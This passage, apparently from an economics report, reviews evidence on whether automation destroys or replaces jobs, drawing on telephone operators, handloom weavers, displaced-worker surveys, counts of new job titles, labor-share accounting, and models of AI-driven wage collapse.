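| Other office clerk | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.31 |

Secretarial work paid about as well as operating a switchboard, but restaurant work paid less. The youngest women were the most likely to end up in restaurant work. For women aged 16 to 20, the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent.

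These shares add up to 100 percent of women with jobs, so when one occupation shrinks, the shares of others must rise even if nobody finds new work. Feigenbaum and Gross calculated that this effect alone would have raised the secretaries' share by 0.18 points and the restaurant workers' by 0.06. The actual increases were much larger, which suggests that employers did hire more secretaries and restaurant workers. In a 2020 version of the study, later revised, Feigenbaum and Gross also found more newspaper advertisements for these jobs after a city switched.

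The evidence that total employment held up is less precise. The lost operator jobs equaled 0.66 percent of all young women in the group, working or not. The best estimate is that the group's employment rate rose by 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. Full replacement of the lost jobs fits the data best, but by the usual statistical standard, the data can't quite rule out that none were replaced. The wage evidence is weaker still. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that pay fell in the affected cities, but they can't rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

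If the jobs did come back, the usual explanation, that cheaper goods leave people more to spend on other things, can't easily account for it. Telephone companies generally raised their rates when they introduced dial service, so customers had no savings to spend elsewhere. Dialing also didn't make other businesses much more productive, since it saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. Feigenbaum and Gross think that employers found new uses for young women who would otherwise have worked for the telephone company. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might have wanted a stenographer for years but been unable to compete with AT&T to hire one.

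The lost jobs were not replaced everywhere. In the cities the Depression hit hardest, employment among young women fell after the switch. Replacement was also weaker in manufacturing cities, where employers mostly wanted men. The cities all lost the same kind of job to the same machine, so whether new work appeared depended on the local economy as well as on the technology.

### Handloom weavers

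The telephone switch affected about 2 percent of young women's jobs, but some machines have taken over the work of a whole trade. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out in *Automation and New Tasks* (2018) that many early inventions of Britain's Industrial Revolution automated the work of skilled spinners and weavers. The displacement was widespread, and the Luddites rioted and broke machines.

The statistician George Henry Wood estimated in 1910 that Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820 and still had as many in 1830. By then their earnings had fallen from more than 20 shillings a week in 1805 to about 6. Food prices had also fallen, but by much less. By 1850 only about 43,000 weavers were left. Much of the fall in pay came before power looms were common, when too many people were entering the trade, so machines were not the only cause.

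By Wood's figures, the number of people in cotton factories rose from about 126,000 in 1820 to 331,000 in 1850. The number of handloom weavers fell from about 240,000 to 43,000 over the same period. The total number of cotton workers hides this displacement because it changed little, from about 366,000 to 374,000. Factory owners preferred women and young people, so a weaver's children were more likely to get work in a mill than he was. Marx wrote in *Capital* that the weavers' extinction took several decades and that many of them starved.

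Wages across Britain also grew slowly for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. He called this "Engels' pause," after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Wages then rose faster than output per worker for the rest of the century.

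A rise of 12 percent in sixty years is about 0.2 percent a year. Over the whole period, this barely meets the wage version's condition on pay. It would not satisfy the stronger claim that workers share in the gains from machinery within their own lifetimes, because most people who started work in 1780 died before wages caught up.

### The Displaced Worker Survey

Every two years since 1984, the US government has asked people whether they lost a job in the previous three years because their employer closed or moved, had too little work or abolished their position. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that from 2023 to 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years, 746,000 more than in the previous survey.

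| Situation in January 2026 | Share of these workers |
|---|---|
| Had a job | 66.1% |
| Unemployed and looking for one | 18.3% |
| Not in the labor force | 15.7% |

The share with jobs fell steeply with age. It was 73 percent for those aged 25 to 54, 57 percent for those aged 55 to 64, and 39 percent for those 65 and older. Some of the oldest presumably retired by choice. The overall rate is fairly typical, as the titles of two earlier Bureau reports show: *Two-thirds of workers displaced from 2013 to 2015 were reemployed* (2016) and *Seventy percent of workers displaced from 2017 to 2019 were reemployed* (2020).

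Of the roughly 1.6 million people who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, compared with 62 percent in the previous survey. The people who matched their old pay therefore numbered roughly 800,000, about a quarter of the 3.3 million displaced workers. The true share with comparable work is somewhat higher, because this calculation leaves out people who lost a part-time job and found a similar one.

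The survey doesn't record whether a machine was responsible for a job loss. An employer can abolish a position because of new software, a merger or a bad year, so the figures describe displaced workers in general. They also mix people who had nearly three years to find a job with people who had only a few weeks, which makes the outcomes look worse than if everybody had been looking for three years. The survey leaves out people who were never hired in the first place, which biases the figures in the opposite direction.

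### Lost records and missing comparisons

Researchers doing historical studies lose track of most of the people they try to follow. Feigenbaum and Gross traced only about one operator in six. Autor and colleagues linked about 35 percent of workers between the 1940 and 1950 censuses. Eisner could include only men who were alive and in the country at both dates, so a farmhand who lost his job and died before 1930 is not in her results. Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women who were hard to trace, and they found that women from cities that switched were no harder to trace than others. That is reassuring about the comparison between cities, but it can't reveal differences that the census never recorded, such as poor health.

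A census taken every ten years also misses what happens in between. In the 1930 census, an operator who was out of work from 1924 to 1928 looks the same as one who found a new job immediately. The studies can therefore show whether displaced people had work a decade later, but not how long it took them to find it.

Comparing places has a different limitation, which is that it misses effects common to all of them. If dial telephones reduced employment by 1 percentage point in every American city, perhaps because displaced operators moved around looking for work, a comparison between cities that switched and cities that didn't would show no effect. This is possible, since some former operators did move away, but too few moved to have changed much elsewhere. The comparison could also miss benefits. If tractors made food cheaper nationwide and families spent the savings on other things, the resulting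 jobs would have appeared in wheat and corn counties alike, and Eisner's method would not detect them.

### Which versions hold up

The employment version of the claim has the most support. Young women in the cities that switched to dial telephones found work about as often as young women elsewhere, and Britain's cotton industry employed as many people after the handloom's decline as before it. But the hardest-hit cities of the 1930s did not replace the operators' jobs, so the claim that employment recovers regardless of economic conditions has already failed. A defender can still reasonably claim that employment usually recovers within a decade or so when the rest of the economy is healthy.

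The historical evidence on the wage version is mixed, and depends on the period and on whose pay is measured. The machines took decades to raise British wages much. The operators' successors kept their employment rate partly by taking lower-paid restaurant work, although there is no good evidence that young women's pay fell overall.

The displaced-worker version of the claim has held up poorly in every case. With some exceptions, older farm workers, operators over 25 and handloom weavers lost work or pay, and many never got it back. In the studies reviewed in the 2020 paper on operators, younger and less skilled workers often suffered the larger losses when an occupation declined, so age doesn't always determine who loses most. Anybody who claims that most displaced workers will have a comparable job within three years has to explain why only about a quarter to a half seem to get one now,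 even with a generous allowance for gaps in the survey. The claim holds only if "comparable" means any job at all, since about two-thirds of displaced workers find one.

The versions differ largely because of who adjusts. Farming and telephone operation shrank in large part because young people went into other work, which they could do only if employers would hire beginners. They also had time. AT&T finished automating its network in 1978, nearly sixty years after it started, so most young women who might have become operators could see well in advance that they needed another plan.

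## Counts of new kinds of work

The young women who might have become telephone operators mostly went into jobs that already existed but had become more plentiful, such as typing letters and serving meals. Economists have measured new work in two ways. Some count new job titles and estimate how many people hold them. Others look at how much of each industry's income goes to workers, and infer from that whether people have gained or lost tasks.

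### Counting job titles

Americans describe their jobs to the Census Bureau in their own words. Clerks use an index of about 30,000 titles to assign each description to one of several hundred occupations. The Bureau adds a title to the index when enough people report it. It added "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018.

In *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, Lin (2009) used revisions of such lists to study how American cities adapt to new technology. He used the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* for 1977 and 1991, and the census index for 2000. Many additions were old titles with a different name or code, including 310 in the 1991 dictionary. After removing these, Lin had 1,152 new titles out of 12,695 in 1977, 830 out of 12,741 in 1991, and 840 out of 30,900 in 2000. The census index divides jobs differently from the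 dictionary, so the falling share doesn't show that new work was becoming less common.

These lists don't say how many people hold each title, and the public census files count workers only by occupation. Lin therefore assumed that the workers in an occupation are spread evenly over its titles:

workers in new work = workers in the occupation × new titles / all titles

If an occupation has 200 titles and 10 of them are new, the method counts 5 percent of its workers as doing new work. In an occupation of 100,000 people, that is 5,000. But if the 10 new titles are rare, the true number might be 500.

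The assumption causes little error when almost all or almost none of an occupation's titles are new. In 2000, 29 of the 30 titles for network and data communications analysts were new, including "chat room host," so nearly everybody in that occupation must have been doing new work. Most occupations had no new titles at all. The risk of error is greatest for occupations with a mix of new and old titles.

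Lin recognized that he would overstate new work if new titles had fewer workers than old ones. He checked this against a special survey from April 1971 that had recorded workers' exact titles. Most of the titles that the 1977 dictionary would list as new had almost no workers in the survey. Some of them presumably grew over the next six years, so the check suggests that he may have overstated new work but doesn't measure by how much.

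In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) extended the count to 1940–2018, using successive editions of the census index. They estimate that most Americans now work in specialties that the index did not list in 1940. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since 1980, most of it has been in highly paid professions, with a smaller share in low-paid services.

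A new title can describe an old activity. People were giving manicures long before 2000, and the title entered the index because the trade had grown. Electricians also existed before solar panels, though installing the panels takes extra skills. This makes the count a poor measure of how unforeseeable new work is. Someone in 1990, for example, might well have guessed that richer customers would pay for more manicures.

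### What workers write on the form

Researchers could check the assumption of evenly spread workers on recent data only by seeing what people had written about their jobs. For a 2026 study, Autor and colleagues used confidential answers that about 18 million workers gave in Census Bureau surveys in 2011 and from 2014 to 2023. A program matched each answer to the closest title listed under the same occupation. If that title was new but the match was weak, the researchers classified the job as old.

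They found that 18.3 percent of workers held titles introduced since 1970. Lin's method, applied to the same period, gives 32.8 percent. The gap varies a great deal between occupations:

| Occupational group | New titles as a share of all titles | Workers who hold new titles |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 44.9% | 7.3% |
| Transportation | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| Professionals | 33.0% | 18.3% |
| Managers | 29.8% | 20.9% |
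| Technicians | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| Health services | 43.0% | 53.7% |
| All workers | 32.8% | 18.3% |

Nearly half the job titles in sales are new, but few salespeople hold them. In health services, new titles have more workers on average than old ones, so Lin's method understates new work there.

The figure of 18.3 percent seems to conflict with the claim that most people work in specialties introduced since 1940. Part of the difference comes from the starting date. A worker whose title entered the index in 1955 is counted as doing new work if the period starts in 1940, but not if it starts in 1970.

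The rest probably comes from the method, because the 2024 estimate relied on shares of titles. If it overstated new work by as much as Lin's method does for the years since 1970, a true share of about 28 percent would have come out as 50 percent. The overstatement is probably smaller, since titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had decades to attract workers. Nobody has checked, because the Bureau changed its occupation codes so much in the 1970s that Autor and colleagues could not match today's workers to earlier new titles.

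The figure of 18.3 percent may be too low, because Autor and colleagues classified doubtful matches as old work and excluded new catch-all titles, such as the general entry for ironworkers that the Bureau created when it split that trade into specialties. Roughly a fifth of American workers have titles less than about fifty years old. The popular claim that most people do jobs that didn't exist in 1940 may be true, but it is much less certain.

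Autor and colleagues also matched workers in the 1950 census and found that 7.2 percent held titles introduced since 1930. That averages 3.6 percent per decade, and 18.3 percent over five decades averages 3.7. They warn against reading these similar rates as a steady flow of new work, because a title gains workers gradually and may later lose them.

### What new work pays

Workers with new titles earned about 17 percent more than other workers in 2011–2023. Most of this gap arises because new titles are more common in well-paid occupations. Within the same detailed occupation, the gap was 2.7 percent. It shrank to 1.8 percent when Autor and colleagues compared workers who were also similar in age, education, sex and race and worked in the same industry and county. The corresponding gap in 1950 was 1.4 percent.

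The premium is larger for work that comes from new technology. Autor and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, sort the new titles into those linked to technology, such as wind turbine erector, and all others. They checked 100 of its answers by hand and agreed with 95. In 2011–2023, the premium for similar workers was 3.8 percent in the technology-linked titles and 1.0 percent in the others.

Recent titles also pay better than older ones. This table gives the approximate percentage by which workers with new titles earned more than similar workers whose titles existed in 1970:

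| Title introduced | All new work | Technology-linked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | +4.7 | +9.1 | +3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −1.3 |

The pattern fits Autor and colleagues' argument that new work supports pay while its expertise is scarce. The pay premium disappears as more people learn the skills or demand for them falls. If this is right, an economy needs a continuing supply of new work to maintain the premium, because each generation of job titles supports pay for only a few decades.

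All the figures in the table come from the same survey years, though, so they don't follow any job title as it ages. The titles of the 1970s may never have paid well. Autor and colleagues think this less likely because the premium falls with age both for technology-linked titles and for the rest, and it would be a coincidence if starting pay had risen over time for both kinds. Their argument is sensible, but following the same titles over several decades would be more convincing.

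Another possibility is that new work attracts people who would have earned more anyway. To examine this, Autor and colleagues followed 1.8 million workers from the 1940 census to the 1950 census. Even among people with similar earnings in 1940, those with new titles in 1950 earned 3.4 percent more than the rest. This comparison reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because earlier earnings don't capture everything about a worker, such as talent that employers had not yet noticed.

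The pay premium for new job titles is weak evidence for the wage version of the new-jobs argument because it compares some workers with others. If machines cut pay in old occupations by a tenth and left pay in new ones unchanged, the premium would rise sharply even though most workers were worse off. A large premium therefore doesn't show that typical pay is holding up, though its disappearance from the newest titles might be a useful warning.

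### Who gets it

New work goes disproportionately to educated people. Among workers in the same occupation, industry and county, those with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely than high school graduates to have a new job title in 2011–2023. Urban workers were 0.4 points more likely than rural workers to have one, which fits Lin's finding that new work tends to appear in cities with many graduates and a wide variety of industries. Women were 1.1 points more likely than men to have one, and Black workers were 0.7 points less likely than white workers.

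Autor and colleagues describe workers under 30 as the most likely to do new work. For 2011–2023, this is true only within occupations, where workers aged 55 to 64 were about 0.8 percentage points less likely than those under 30 to hold a new title. Across occupations, workers under 30 were slightly less likely than older workers to hold one, because they are more often in occupations with little new work. These gaps are small next to the average likelihood of 18.3 percent, and they can't explain why displaced workers over 55 are so much less likely than younger ones to find another job.

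The kind of new work open to people without a degree has changed more than their access to it. In 1940–50, production and clerical jobs, which were in the middle of the pay scale, made up more than 40 percent of the new work done by people with less than four years of college. Today they make up less than a quarter, and health and personal services, which usually pay less, make up a larger share. A factory worker without a degree can still find new work, but it is less likely than before to match his old pay.

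### Where new titles come from

According to the new-jobs argument, machines that save labor also lead to new work. To test whether this happens within occupations, Autor and colleagues (2024) compared the text of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They classified a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers in an occupation do. For example, a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine resembled the work of mail handlers. They classified a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces. A 1999 patent on strengthening and repairing fingernails, for instance, resembled what nail technicians offer. A patent could be both or neither.

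Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new titles and more workers. Automation patents did not lead to new titles, and they reduced employment in the occupations they affected. The two kinds of patent tend to affect the same occupations, which makes this a demanding test. To check whether the inventions were the cause, Autor and colleagues used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and found the same pattern.

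New work comes from other inventions and from changes in what people want to buy, so it doesn't automatically follow in the occupations that machines take over. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it affected, while changes in the population's age created demand for new personal services. The comparison can't rule out that automation creates new work in other occupations, for instance if cheaper mail left families with more money to spend on manicures.

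Government spending can also produce new work. During the Second World War, the U.S. government paid for large factories in many counties that had not been major manufacturing centers. In their 2026 study, Autor and colleagues compared these counties with similar ones that got no factory. In 1940 the two groups had the same share of workers in new work. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with factories, and nearly all the difference was in technology-linked job titles. Much of this new work went to people who already lived and worked there in 1940.

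An extra 0.35 points is small, but it is evidence about the cause. It fits Hansen's view that workers find new jobs when investment is high. It also means a high rate of new work in the 1940s doesn't show what the market would have produced without the factories.

### Why a count of titles is a weak test

Even a perfect count of new work would not show whether there was enough work for everyone. The 18.3 percent figure is a share of employed people, so, like the share in services, it would rise if old jobs disappeared, even if no new ones appeared. A new job title may also replace an old one that described much the same work.

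The count also depends on how much effort the Census Bureau puts into its index. The Bureau added very few titles in 1990 and 2010, which Autor and colleagues attribute to administrative priorities, not to a lack of new work, so they merged those editions with later ones. But anyone who saw few new titles in the next edition would have to check whether the Bureau had been looking for them before concluding that little new work had appeared.

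The evidence also arrives late. The last edition of the index that Autor and colleagues could use dates from 2018, so they counted a worker who took up a new occupation in 2021 as doing old work. The delay can be much longer. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, but "Airplane designer" didn't enter the index until 1950. Autor and colleagues propose looking for new occupations directly in what people write on their forms, which could find them sooner and more often. Until somebody does this regularly, a count of titles can't show whether AI is producing new work fast enough.

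### Inferring new tasks from the labor share

Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid the problems with job titles by using each industry's labor share. Displacement lowers this share and reinstatement raises it, so changes in the share should reflect the balance between the two, even when new tasks never get a job title.

Their model arranges the tasks needed to make a product in a line from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest, including any new ones, which the model assumes people do better. In the simplest case,

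labor share = N − I

Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.4, so workers receive 60 percent of income. If machines take over more tasks and I rises to 0.5, the labor share drops to 50 percent. If new tasks then raise N to 1.1, they replace the oldest tasks, which machines were doing, and the labor share returns to 60 percent.

In practice, the labor share also changes when wages rise faster than the cost of machines, even if nobody's tasks change. The general formula allows for this:

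labor share = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × (r / w)^(1 − σ)]

Here Γ is the part of production that people do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the task content. The letters w and r are the costs of labor and machinery, each adjusted for productivity, and σ measures how easily producers can replace one task with another. Acemoglu and Restrepo set σ at 0.8, based on an earlier estimate.

They then work backward from the data:

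1. They measure how much an industry's labor share has changed.
2. They calculate how much of the change is due to the relative costs of labor and machinery.
3. They attribute whatever is left to a change in task content.
4. They average this over five years. If the average is negative, they count it as displacement, and if it is positive, as reinstatement.
5. They add up the industries, giving more weight to those that pay more of the country's wages.

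For example, if an industry has a labor share of 60 percent and its adjusted cost of labor rises by 10 percent relative to that of machinery, then according to the model, this alone should raise the labor share by about (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) × 10 percent, or 0.8 percent. If the share instead falls by 5 percent, from 60 to 57, the remainder is −5.8 percent, all of which Acemoglu and Restrepo would count as displacement.

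#### Weaker reinstatement after 1987

They applied this method to 43 private industries for 1947–1987 and to 61 for 1987–2017. The table shows how much each effect added to or subtracted from total pay per head of population:

| Percent per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of productivity (output per head) | +2.40 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
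| Displacement and reinstatement together | −0.01 | −0.35 |
| Actual growth of total pay per head | +2.5 | +1.33 |

The remaining effects, from industries growing at different rates and from changes in relative costs, were small.

In the four decades after World War II, new tasks made up for almost all of the work lost to machines. After 1987, the rate at which machines displaced work rose by nearly half, and the rate at which new tasks added work fell by about a quarter, so new tasks replaced only half of what workers lost. Over thirty years, this shortfall reduced the demand for labor by about 10 percent. Displacement was strongest in manufacturing, at about 1.1 percent a year.

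Growth in total pay per head slowed by nearly 1.2 points, mostly because productivity grew more slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that automation can speed up without making the economy much more productive because some machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace. A company that replaces its staff with a mediocre automated telephone service saves too little money to create much demand for other work.

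As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread in the nineteenth century, the share of American farm income that went to hired labor fell from 33 percent in 1850 to 17 percent in later decades. The labor share in industry rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890, which Acemoglu and Restrepo read as a sign of many new tasks. Industry also paid out more of its income in wages than farming did, so the shift from farming to industry further raised the demand for labor. The farm figures leave out what farmers earned from their own work, which exaggerates the effect of this shift. After 1987, by contrast, production moved from manufacturing to services, which had similar labor shares, so the move had little effect on overall demand for labor.

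#### How far to trust the estimates

This accounting calculates reinstatement as a remainder, without observing new tasks, so anything else that raises an industry's labor share will look like reinstatement. It also assumes competitive markets. If a few companies gain the power to raise prices and keep the extra profit, the labor share falls, and the method counts this as displacement even if no machine is involved. If a strong union wins its members a larger part of the profits, that could look like reinstatement. So some of the apparent weakening after 1987 may reflect changes in market power or bargaining.

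The method also assumes that an industry either automates or creates new tasks in any five-year period, but not both. If carmakers replace welders with robots and hire technicians for new tasks, and the two effects on the labor share cancel out, the method detects neither. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore regard both estimates as minimums. The assumption matters more for comparing periods than for either period alone, because if industries began to do both at once more often after 1987, measured reinstatement could fall even though people were gaining as many new tasks as before. The net figure of −0.35 percent a year doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is more reliable than the two separate rates.

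Acemoglu and Restrepo's results changed little when they tried other values of σ or included the income of the self-employed. Task content shifted against workers in industries that had adopted more robots, and in workers' favor in industries with more of Lin's new titles. Both relationships remained after they allowed for Chinese imports and for companies buying parts abroad. But new titles alone explained only about 12 percent of the differences between industries, and robots about 18 percent, so much of what they attribute to tasks has no direct confirmation.

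They also considered whether tasks had stayed the same and technology had only made workers and machines better at what they already did. Productivity would have had to grow several times as much as it did for this to explain the observed labor shares. That is good evidence against one rival explanation, though it doesn't rule out market power as another.

The two measures of new work don't agree perfectly. Titles accumulated at about the same rate in 1930–1950 as in the five decades after 1970, whereas reinstatement weakened after 1987. Both could be right, since the periods differ and a title can spread without raising the labor share. Patent data give some support to the more pessimistic measure. Autor and colleagues (2024) found signs that automation had reduced the demand for labor more strongly since 1980 than before, while augmentation had not grown stronger. They caution that their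 patent measures are too rough to settle this.

The accounting is a better test of the new-jobs argument than a count of job titles because its results could have contradicted the argument, and to some extent they did. Anyone who believed in 1987 that new tasks reliably make up for lost ones should have expected the postwar balance between them to continue. It did not continue over the next thirty years, so the balance was not guaranteed.

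This doesn't refute the employment version. Total pay can grow through higher wages or through more jobs, and the accounting doesn't separate them. Employment among Americans aged 25 to 54 held up despite the weaker reinstatement, so growing demand for existing tasks must have kept many of them in work. The wage version is harder to defend. Total pay per head hardly grew between 2000 and 2017, so if pay rose for the best-paid workers, it must have risen very little or fallen for the rest.

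The estimates stop in 2017, before companies used language models at work. Updating them would help, but only after a delay, because the average for each year includes the next two years. A collapse of reinstatement in 2026 would not fully appear until the data for 2028 were available.

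## Models in which AI can also do the new work

Acemoglu and Restrepo's accounting shows how well new tasks made up for lost ones in the past. It can't show whether new tasks will do so in the future, because the model behind it assumes that people do them. In some newer models, AI can also do the new tasks. Everybody in these models still has work, but pay can collapse or become a tiny share of a much larger economy.

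### The assumption that people get the new tasks

In the task model, machines can do the tasks up to point I on the line, and people do the rest, up to N. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, explain how firms choose when both could do a task. They compare the cost of one unit of output:

cost with a person = hourly wage / units a person makes in an hour

cost with a machine = hourly cost of the machine / units it makes in an hour

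The key assumption is that people's productivity relative to machines rises along the line from older to newer tasks, so people have their greatest advantage in the newest ones.

Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and a machine costs $20 an hour. In an old task, the worker and the machine each make one unit an hour, so a unit costs $30 with the worker and $20 with the machine, and the firm uses the machine. In a new task, the worker makes three units an hour and the machine still makes one. A unit now costs $10 with the worker, so the firm hires one. But if the machine can also make three units an hour, a unit costs about $7 with the machine, and the firm uses it for the new task from the start.

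In that case *I* rises as fast as *N*. In the extreme version, which Acemoglu and Restrepo work out, *I* has caught up with *N* and households save enough to make machines cheap. Machines then do every task, so labor's share of income is zero and new tasks can keep appearing without creating jobs.

Acemoglu and Restrepo use their assumption to answer Leontief's comparison of workers with horses. They argue that people have an advantage in new and more complex tasks, whereas horses had no such advantage. As evidence that new tasks create jobs, they report that occupations with a 10 percentage point higher share of new job titles grew about 5 percent faster over the following decade.

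This is good evidence that people got a lot of new work between 1980 and 2007. But the census index lists only people's jobs. A new task that machines do from the start never enters it, so these data can't show how often machines got the new tasks. To check the assumption, researchers would have to list new tasks whether people or machines do them, perhaps from companies' descriptions of their own processes, and then find out what share went to people. They would also have to leave out better tools for old tasks, which *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) treats as a separate kind of technical change.

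The 2016 model also includes a mechanism that might restore the balance between lost and new tasks. Inventors choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labor becomes cheaper relative to machines, so replacing people saves less money and inventing tasks for them becomes more profitable. After a chance burst of automation, employment and the labor share return to their old levels. If automation has become permanently easier than creating new tasks, they settle at lower levels. If machines are cheap enough relative to wages, automation continues until it reaches every task.

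This correction depends on labor becoming cheaper, so it could take effect only after workers have suffered. It also implies that research shifts toward tools for workers when labor becomes cheap, which patents could show. In the patent evidence since 1980, automation's effect on labor demand grew stronger and augmentation's did not. This gives the prediction little support, though the measures are rough.

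As long as some tasks remain for people, automation in this model raises wages in the long run, because the gains lead households to build more machines, which make the remaining workers more productive. But it also lowers employment, because richer households choose to work less. The employment version of the new-jobs argument could therefore fail even though the typical worker is better off.

### How long new tasks stay with people

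The stock of human work depends on how long people keep each new task as well as on how many appear. A made-up example shows how much this matters. If n new tasks appear each year, and people do each of them for T years before machines take over, then

tasks that people are doing = n × T

If 100 new tasks appear each year and T is 40 years, people are doing 4,000 tasks at any time. If T drops to 2 years, they are doing only 200, even though new tasks appear at the same rate. Keeping the total at 4,000 would require 2,000 new tasks a year.

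The stock corresponds to N − I in the task model. If N rises by 0.015 a year and I lags it by 40 years, N − I is 0.6, and in the simplest case workers receive 60 percent of income. With a lag of 2 years, N − I is 0.03 and they receive 3 percent.

The decline could be slow. Suppose people keep each existing task for its full 40 years, but keep tasks invented from now on for only 2. People would be doing 3,200 tasks after ten years, 2,200 after twenty and 200 after forty. New job titles could keep appearing at the usual rate throughout.

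The example counts tasks, not workers. If each remaining task employed twenty times as many people, total employment would be unchanged. AI might also speed up the invention of new tasks. Still, researchers could measure T by recording when people first did a task for pay and when machines took over most of it. T also affects whether people bother to learn the work. If training takes a year, workers have 39 years to earn back its cost when T is 40 years, but only one year when T is 2.

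People's advantage in new work also depends partly on skills they learn from colleagues. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which beginners do routine work for experts and become as skilled as the expert they work for. Beginners have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't have yet, so they can offer the best experts only their labor in return for training. If machines take over some of the routine work, the best experts need fewer beginners, and some beginners end up with worse mentors. Output rises at first, but the best methods spread more slowly, and growth can fall even if just as many beginners have jobs.

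The effect reverses if AI lets the best experts run so much more work that they take on more beginners in total. Ide acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on how AI affects which firms and mentors beginners go to. Researchers would have to track this, because a count of entry-level jobs would not show it.

### New jobs made of old tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new tasks are really new. They divide work into basic operations, such as recalling a theory or recognizing the expression on a student's face, and argue that new jobs only combine these operations in new ways. Their example is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems. A prompt engineer decides what result he wants, drafts an instruction, reads and judges the output, and decides whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI systems existed.

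If this is right, we can know that machines could do a job without foreseeing the job, because machines that can do every basic operation could do any job made of those operations.

The weak point is the assumption that a machine able to do each operation can also combine them into a job. A machine might do each operation well and still lose track of the plan for a whole lesson. Korinek and Suh count keeping track of the plan as another operation, which makes their assumption hard to refute, because anything machines fail at can be added to the list of operations. A fair test would list a new job's operations in advance, find AI systems that can do all of them, and check whether those systems can do the job.

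Their model ranks the basic operations by how much computation a machine needs for each, and machines take over harder ones every year. Production needs all the operations together, so plentiful machines make the remaining human work more valuable. This lasts only up to a point:

share of tasks at which labor stops being scarce = K / (K + L)

Here K is the amount of machinery and L is the amount of labor, measured so that a unit of either does the same amount of work in a task both can do.

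Korinek and Suh give an example in which capital (K) is 10 and labor (L) is 1. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, reaching nearly seven times their level before any automation. They then fall by about 85 percent, back to where they began, by the time machines can do 91 percent. People are still needed for the other 9 percent of tasks, but there are more workers than those tasks can employ at the earlier wage. In this economy, people could not predict the collapse from a long record of automation and rising wages.

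They also simulate four scenarios, two of which end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can:

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and some tasks are always too complex | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
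| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With Korinek and Suh's starting values, wages collapse to about 36 percent of their initial level. In the AGI scenarios they stay there while output eventually grows by 18 percent a year, so the wage version of the claim fails badly. The employment version holds by assumption, because the model has a fixed amount of labor and no unemployment.

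Whether wages collapse depends partly on how fast people build machines. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, Korinek and Suh's figures imply that wages grow fastest when automation takes over 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Above that rate wages grow more slowly, and above 18 percent they eventually collapse. These thresholds come from illustrative values, so they show how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

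Other changes to the model can reverse the result. If production also needs minerals in fixed supply, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. If AI speeds up research enough, wages grow explosively even after machines have taken over most work. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely, but they don't combine them in one model.

The most useful data would be estimates of the share of tasks machines still can't do, and of whether that share is falling toward zero or leveling off. Wages alone would not distinguish the scenarios in time. Five years in, wages would have collapsed in both the aggressive AGI scenario and the bout of automation, and they would recover only in the second. Anyone who promised workers a recovery should be able to identify the tasks that machines still couldn't do.

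### When growth no longer needs people

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from two premises. Machines can do any valuable work if they have enough computing power, or compute, and the amount of compute grows without limit. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

work done = human labor + compute used / compute needed to replace one worker

He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must increase for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, and its price won't rise without limit. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design and customer support as examples.

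Restrepo proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. Suppose machines grow food and people deliver it. If compute doubles, the harvest doubles too, but the number of drivers stays the same and the extra food rots on the farms. The value of a delivery so rises until it is worth using compute for deliveries too, however much compute they require. Any bottleneck left entirely to a fixed number of people would sooner or later limit growth in the same way.

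Once this has happened, output is a sum:

output = A × (Q + CEU × H) + value of the work left only to people

Q is the amount of compute, and A is the extra output that one more unit of compute produces. H is the number of workers who compete with AI. CEU stands for "compute-equivalent units," the compute needed to replace one of these workers at the most demanding task that worker can do. With several skills, CEU × H becomes a sum over the skills.

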